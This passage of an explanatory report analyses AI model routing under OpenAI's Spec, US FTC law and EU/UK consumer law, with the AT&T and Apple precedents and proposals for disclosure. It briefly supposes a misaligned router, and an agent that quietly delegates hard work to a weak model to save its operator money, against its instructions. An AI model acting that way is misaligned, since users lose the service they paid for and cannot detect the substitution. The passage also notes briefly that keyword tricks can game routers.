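Some of OpenAI's other commitments could extend to routing. For its own products, including ChatGPT, it promises more transparency whenever it significantly changes how its models behave, for example through hidden instructions. Replacing the model arguably changes an answer more than most hidden instructions do. But OpenAI does not explicitly apply the promise to routing, and it only encourages outside developers to follow the same principle. It gives developers broad freedom because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. Competition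 may limit restrictions users can see, such as refusals, but it works less well for routing policies because a user who gets a weak answer cannot easily tell that a competitor would have used a better model.

The router also affects how much protection users get from the existing rules. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, GPT-5 Thinking complied 89% of the time and GPT-5 Instant 82%. Among later models, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. A router that sent a random 80% of the test requests to GPT-5 Instant and the rest to GPT-5 Thinking would have produced 83.4% compliance. The scores also show that models don't always follow written rules even after training, so extending the Spec to routers would not guarantee that they followed it.

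The documents are more relevant to routing done by a full language model, such as an AI agent that hands parts of a job to other models. Under the Spec, an agent must agree with the user on the limits of its task, which can include time and money, and must keep any agents it delegates to within those limits. It also must not adopt goals that its instructions don't call for. An OpenAI agent that gave the hard parts of a proof to a weak model just to save OpenAI money would break that rule. It is less clear whether OpenAI could instruct the agent to do this, because the root-level rule outranks the company's own system messages but mentions only revenue and upselling, not costs.

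## What disclosure, contracts and consumer law can correct

Consumer law covers some routing that AI companies' own rules don't. A regulator can often compare what a company told its customers with what it supplied, without first finding out why the two differ. This means an operator can break the law because of a bug, and a router that cuts costs as its operator intended can be legal if the operator describes it honestly.

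The clearest violation is naming a premium model and answering with a cheaper one. An "auto" mode advertised as choosing the best model is harder to judge if it also weighs the operator's costs. Switching models after a user reaches a usage limit is usually lawful if the operator disclosed it, although the wording and timing of the notice matter.

### Why deception needs no intent

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the FTC Act's ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It still uses the test for deception in its 1983 policy statement (FTC, 1983). A practice is deceptive if the company says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and if the matter is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

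The test concerns the effect on consumers, and a mistaken label can mislead them as badly as a lie. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Fair (2019) points out in *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement* that the agency also does not have to prove actual injury.

Evidence of intent can still make a case easier to win. The FTC presumes that an interpretation of a claim is reasonable if the company intended customers to understand it that way, and that an omitted fact is material if the company knew customers needed it.

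A service that puts a premium model's name on an answer makes an express claim, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. If a cheaper model wrote the answer, the operator could not defend itself by showing that the cheaper model was just as good, because the FTC does not require consumers' preferences to be objectively justified. Offering refunds to dissatisfied customers would not be a defense either. When Perplexity's subscribers found the wrong model name on their answers in November 2025, the company called it a bug. Even if correct, that explanation would not by itself defeat a charge of deception.

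*Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (Daily Journal, 2026) describes a proposed class action filed in a California federal court on June 17. The suit alleges that Perplexity sharply reduced access to its Deep Research feature on the $20-a-month Pro plan and rerouted queries to less capable models without adequate disclosure. The two plaintiffs say the company draws customers into fixed-term contracts and then cuts the service partway through (Konnath, 2026, *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*). The reports of the filing do not establish that these allegations are true. The FTC Act gives individuals no right to sue, so cases like this have to rely on other grounds, such as state consumer law or breach of contract.

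### What an auto mode promises

An auto mode that names no model can still mislead users through its description. The table applies the FTC's test to four invented descriptions of a router that sends many hard questions to the weak model.

| Description | If the router is misaligned | If the router is cutting costs as intended |
|---|---|---|
| "Sends hard questions to our reasoning model" | False | False |
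| "Chooses the best model for your question" | Probably misleading | Probably misleading, unless users understand that cost counts |
| "Designed to balance answer quality against our costs" | True of the design | True |
| "Auto", with no explanation | Depends on what users expect | Depends on what users expect |

The cause matters mainly for the third description. A claim about results is false if the router doesn't deliver them, whatever the cause, but a claim about what the operator designed can be true even when the router does something else. Even so, an operator that keeps describing the design after learning that the router doesn't follow it may be misleading people by omission.

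The FTC generally ignores exaggerations that consumers don't take seriously, but it rejected a company's argument that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was ordinary sales talk. An operator might make the same argument about "best", but "chooses the best model for your question" describes a specific function, so users have more reason to rely on it. The claim could be deceptive even if most users assumed that cost played some part, as long as a significant minority of reasonable users thought it meant the best model for them.

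Silence is harder to challenge, because the FTC does not treat every omission of a useful fact as deceptive. Two of its older cases could support opposite conclusions about an unexplained Auto button. In one, the FTC dismissed a complaint that buyers would think Alaska Natives had made an Alaska seller's unmarked craft goods by hand, because nobody had shown that buyers assumed this. In the other, a dealer sold late-model used cars at close to list price without revealing how previous users had treated them. The FTC found that some buyers would infer from the price that the cars had not been treated badly.

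A person on a free plan may well expect the operator to cut costs, but someone paying $200 a month may assume, like the car buyers, that the price covers the strongest model whenever it would help. A survey of subscribers would be good evidence of what they expect.

An operator also needs a reasonable basis for any objective claim about its router. If it advertises that Auto saves money without lowering quality, it should have tests to support that. Wang and colleagues found that none of 14 commercial settings beat a random router at the same cost, which suggests that some operators would struggle to show that their routing adds value, at least on the questions tested.

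### When routing is unfair without being deceptive

A practice can be unfair under the FTC Act even if it misleads nobody. According to the FTC (2025), a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition.

It would be difficult to bring a case over Mahmood's two-model example, because the operator saves more than the user loses and could share the saving through a lower price. Deliberate slowing would be much easier to challenge, because the user loses about 14 times what the operator saves, and even passing on the whole saving would not make up for the loss.

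Whether users can avoid the injury depends partly on the product. A subscriber who can select the strong model by hand can easily avoid it, but only if the operator has made clear that Auto might not use that model. Someone whose plan offers only automatic selection would have to change plans or leave the service, and leaving may not be realistic if they have paid for a year in advance.

### A clerical error in Hungary

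The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading conduct toward consumers. A practice is misleading if it gives false information, or otherwise deceives the average consumer, about something such as a product's main characteristics or price. It must also be likely to cause a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made, such as renewing a subscription. The directive separately covers misleading omissions.

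In *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide how this applies to an honest mistake. A cable television subscriber named Szabó had asked the company UPC which period his latest invoice covered. UPC told him that it ran until February 10, 2011, but the correct date was a month earlier. Szabó canceled with effect from February 10 and was then billed 5,243 forints for the extra service. He had also been paying another provider for the same period.

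The Hungarian authorities fined UPC 25,000 forints, nearly five times the extra charge. A Budapest court canceled the fine. It described the mistake as an isolated clerical error involving one customer, found no intention to mislead, and noted that Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere.

The CJEU held that false information given to a single consumer can be a misleading commercial practice. It did so against its Advocate General's advice, according to Lexgo's *ECJ further extends scope of Unfair Commercial Practices Directive*. It made no difference that the error was allegedly unintentional or that the cost was small, according to the law firm Freeths' *Franchise Bulletin* (2015). IPPT's *Communication of erroneous information to only one single consumer* makes clear that the authorities also did not have to show separately that the trader, UPC, had failed to take proper professional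 care.

A bug that puts the wrong model's name on one subscriber's answers could therefore break EU law if the false name is likely to affect a decision. One wrong label on a cake recipe might not affect any decision, but a month of wrong labels could easily persuade someone to renew an expensive plan.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains similar rules on misleading actions and omissions, which have applied since April 2025. The Act also lets the Competition and Markets Authority decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Previously, the authority had to take such cases to court.

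These rules protect consumers, so they don't cover many people who use AI at work. Under the EU directive, a retired mathematician who subscribes to a model for a hobby is a consumer, but a software firm that buys the same model for its engineers is not and would have to rely mainly on its contract.

### Changes during a subscription

The EU's Digital Content Directive, which took effect in 2022, requires a digital service to match its description in the contract and to have the quality and performance that consumers can reasonably expect from a service of its kind. If the service falls short, the consumer can ask the supplier to fix it and may then be entitled to pay less or end the contract. The consumer doesn't have to prove that the supplier was at fault. The directive can also cover free plans, if users provide personal data that the company uses for more than running the service.

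When a problem appears during a subscription to a continuing service, the supplier has to prove that it met the contract. This rule could matter a great deal in routing disputes, because only the operator has the logs. If a subscriber has evidence that a cheaper model answered in place of the named one, the operator would have to show what it supplied.

Suppose a plan costs €20 a month, and access to the premium model accounts for €8 of its value. If a fault replaces that model for half the month, a proportionate price reduction would be €4. The reduction would be the same if managers had replaced it to save money.

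A usage limit that the operator disclosed before the sale is usually part of what the customer bought. If a contract allows 100 reasoning requests a week and names the model that will handle any beyond that, a subscriber who is switched to that model on the 101st request gets the agreed service. A vaguer notice, such as a statement that the service "may continue with another available model", leaves more room for dispute because the customer cannot tell how much weaker the replacement might be.

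Lowering the limit later is a change to the service. If a change isn't needed to keep the service working as agreed, the Digital Content Directive allows it only if the contract permits it and gives a valid reason. The supplier must tell consumers clearly about the change and cannot charge them extra for it. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the supplier must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer has at least 30 days to end the contract without charge.

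For example, an operator might cut the weekly allowance on an annual plan from 100 reasoning requests to 40 in the sixth month. Many subscribers could then cancel and recover the unused part of their payment, unless the operator let them keep the old allowance at no extra cost. A company that introduces a new default model can avoid many disputes by keeping the old one available to subscribers who chose it by name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

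Companies often use their terms of service to reserve the right to change the service. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for users outside Europe allowed it to change its services for reasons including safety, new technology and ordinary product development. OpenAI promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that would materially harm users, but not of a change of model. In the United States, such a clause may help an operator answer a claim for breach of contract. It would not necessarily help against a charge of deception, because the FTC's position is that fine print might not correct a misleading headline.

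The same terms required most US users to settle disputes through individual arbitration. Few people would arbitrate over part of a $20 subscription, so a contractual right may have little practical value unless a regulator intervenes.

### AT&T's "unlimited" data

The closest American precedent for a hidden limit is the FTC's 2014 lawsuit against AT&T over mobile data plans sold as unlimited. Starting in 2011, AT&T slowed customers' connections once they had used a certain amount of data in a month, sometimes as little as two gigabytes. The FTC alleged that some speeds fell by nearly 90% and that AT&T had not adequately disclosed the practice. It called the slowing both unfair and deceptive.

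AT&T replied that it had been open about the policy. It had put notices on bills, issued a press release and sent text messages to customers before slowing their data. In 2019 the company settled, agreeing to pay current and former customers $60 million and to disclose such restrictions prominently. It had slowed data for more than 3.5 million customers, so the payment averaged about $17 each.

AT&T's case suggests that notices are a weak defense when they contradict a plan's main selling point. An AI company that sells "unlimited" access to a premium model and then switches heavy users to a cheaper one would face the same problem. But a customer with a slow connection still receives the same web page, only later, and can measure the speed with a free test, while an AI subscriber who gets a weak proof may not realize anything is wrong. The comparison also doesn't apply to an auto mode that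 never promised unlimited use of any model. And because AT&T settled, no court decided whether its notices were sufficient.

### Apple's older iPhones

Apple's case is closer to an unexplained change in routing. In January 2017 Apple released a software update that slowed some older iPhones with worn batteries to stop them from shutting down suddenly. It did not clearly tell owners about the slowdown. Apple confirmed the practice that December, after speed tests had made people suspicious.

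Apple then apologized and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29. Another update let owners check their battery's condition and turn off the slowing. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle a class action by US customers, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to pay $113 million to settle claims by 33 states and the District of Columbia. French authorities obtained €25 million from Apple for its failure to inform consumers.

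Reducing waiting times might likewise be a sound technical reason for an operator to move users to a quicker model, but it would not justify hiding the change. Apple later added a switch, also a kind of manual override, that let owners decide whether to accept the risk of shutdowns.

Apple's financial incentive differed from an AI operator's. Critics accused Apple of encouraging people to buy new phones, but it did not save computing costs each time an old one ran slowly. An AI operator that charges a flat subscription can save money on every request it keeps on a weak model. Apple's customers also owned their phones and could compare their speed before and after the update, while ChatGPT's users have no copy of last month's router to test.

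### The same violation with different consequences

When a company has misled consumers, what it has to pay still depends partly on the cause. Suppose an operator tells subscribers that it sends hard questions to its strongest model. As in the earlier example, a faulty update in March keeps many of these questions on the weak model and saves the operator $2,000 a day. In April an engineer explains the fault, and managers decide to keep the savings.

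| Consequence | March, when nobody knows of the fault | April, after managers decide to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim misleads consumers | Yes | Yes |
| A regulator can order the company to stop | Yes | Yes |
| The FTC can obtain refunds after an order | Probably not | Much more likely |
| Managers may be personally liable in the US | Unlikely | Possible |
| Likely size of a fine in the EU | Smaller | Larger |

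The refunds differ because of limits on the FTC's powers. After issuing an order against a company, the agency can ask a court to award consumers money only if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". The engineer's report would be strong evidence of that from April onward. For March, the company might have to correct its claims but be allowed to keep the $62,000 it saved.

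The FTC used to have a simpler way to get refunds, which Fair's 2019 outline describes at length. The Supreme Court ended that in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, ruling that the part of the act that lets the agency seek injunctions does not let it seek money. AT&T settled before that decision, so its $60 million settlement may be more than the FTC could win in a similar case today. Subscribers can still seek damages themselves, and an honest mistake is generally no defense to a claim for breach of contract.

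Civil penalties, which go beyond compensation, also depend on what a company knew. A company that breaks an existing FTC order can face a penalty for each violation. The FTC can also penalize a company that was not part of an earlier case, if the company knew the practice was unlawful and the FTC had already issued a written decision against it. New kinds of routing are unlikely to have been covered by such a decision, so the FTC can't easily use this power against them.

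Under a Ninth Circuit ruling published by FindLaw, managers are personally liable for a deception only if they took part in it or had authority to control it. They must also have known about the misrepresentation, been recklessly indifferent to the truth or deliberately avoided learning it. A manager who told engineers not to investigate why costs had fallen could meet the knowledge requirement through deliberate avoidance. Tushnet (2014), discussing an earlier appeal, notes that intent to defraud isn't necessary.

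EU law similarly separates the violation from the punishment. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities can order a company to stop an unfair practice without proving intention or negligence. When they set a fine, they consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, what the company did to repair the harm and how much it gained. A company that found a fault quickly and compensated its subscribers should therefore pay less than one that kept the money.

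The cause should also determine what a regulator orders the company to do. In two of the remedies that Fair lists, the phone maker HTC had to issue patches for security flaws, and Apple had to honor an old promise of free technical support. A misaligned router calls for a remedy like HTC's, with retraining and tests to check the result. If the operator chose to cut costs, retraining would be pointless, and the operator should either supply the model it promised or change the promise.

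### No general duty to name the model

Neither the FTC Act nor the EU and UK laws on unfair practices expressly require a service to name the model that answered. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but doesn't require them to name the model in that notice. A service can therefore offer an auto mode without naming the model it picks, as long as it doesn't mislead people about how the mode works.

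The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law. The Commission's 2025 consultation covered manipulative design, addictive features, unfair personalization and problems with subscriptions, and its work program scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal would bind companies only after the European Parliament and the member states adopted it, which usually takes more than a year. Rules on subscriptions could affect how operators announce lower limits, but there is no reason yet to expect the act to require operators to name models.

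In the United States, if an FTC rule required accurate model labels, the agency could seek refunds for mislabeling caused by a bug as well as for deliberate substitution. Anyone who breaks such a rule is liable for the injury to consumers, whatever they knew at the time. Before it starts to write the rule, however, the FTC must have reason to believe that mislabeling is prevalent. The existing audits provide limited evidence of this because they mostly cover resellers.

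### What a useful disclosure would contain

A disclosure is most useful beside the answer. It should give the model's name, its thinking level and the reason for any switch, such as a usage limit, an outage or a safety rule. The subscriber with the theorem could then see at once whether the weekly allowance had run out. The notice would not explain why the router had classified the proof as easy, so the subscriber could not use it to tell a misaligned router from a cost-cutting one.

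Before selling a subscription, the operator should state in one sentence whether its costs or capacity affect Auto's choice of model. It should also say how the user can choose a stronger model and what happens when an allowance runs out. A dated record of later changes and faults would help subscribers connect a sudden drop in quality with its cause. The operator should automatically credit anyone who paid for a named model and didn't get it.

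The operator should also publish results on a standard set of hard problems, and a target it set beforehand. Suppose the strong model solves 60% of them, the operator's target for Auto is 55%, and Auto actually solves 42%. The operator knowingly gave up 5 percentage points to save money or time. The other 13 points are a shortfall from its stated target, and better training or a repair might recover them. Without the target, an outsider couldn't tell how much of the 18-point gap the operator intended.

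Standard measurements of this kind have a precedent in home insulation. Buyers once had no common way to compare how well products worked, so the FTC required sellers to use a specified test and disclose the result, known as the R-value. It based the general requirement on unfairness, since buyers could not reasonably avoid a poor choice without the information. A score for routers would be harder to design because users ask for many different things and the models change every few months.

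### Objections to disclosure

Users don't need a router's code, training data or exact cost weight, which operators can reasonably withhold as trade secrets. Operators may also object to sharing test results, but these would reveal much less, since even a complete record of a router's choices may not be enough to determine its cost weight. Microsoft already tells customers roughly how much predicted quality its Balanced and Cost modes may give up, so at least one large company considers that information safe to share.

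A better objection is that users would exploit a detailed description. If people learned that certain words trigger escalation, they would add them to every prompt, leaving the strong model less capacity for requests that need it. Kassem and colleagues' experiment with added keywords suggests that this tactic would often work. An operator should therefore disclose what its router is meant to achieve but not the cues it uses. A precise explanation of safety switches could also help someone evade them, but the operator can still show which model answered and give "safety" as the reason.

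Operators can also game a disclosure requirement. If they had to report only the percentage of requests they send to the strong model, they could raise it cheaply by sending that model short, easy questions. A score on hard problems is a better measure if an independent tester uses a mix of secret and new problems, as an auditor of an auto mode would.

Many users will ignore whatever the operator publishes. In an older FTC case, an examiner found that very few readers, if any, would bother with the fine print in a store's advertisements. People may also stop noticing a model's name when it appears beside every answer. Users who do read the disclosure may have no better option, particularly on a free plan.

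Published test results can be useful even if most subscribers never see them. Journalists and competitors can use them to compare services, and a company that buys thousands of subscriptions can write a minimum score into its contract. An operator that publishes a false score has made an express claim, so the FTC could act against it without having to show why the router performed badly.
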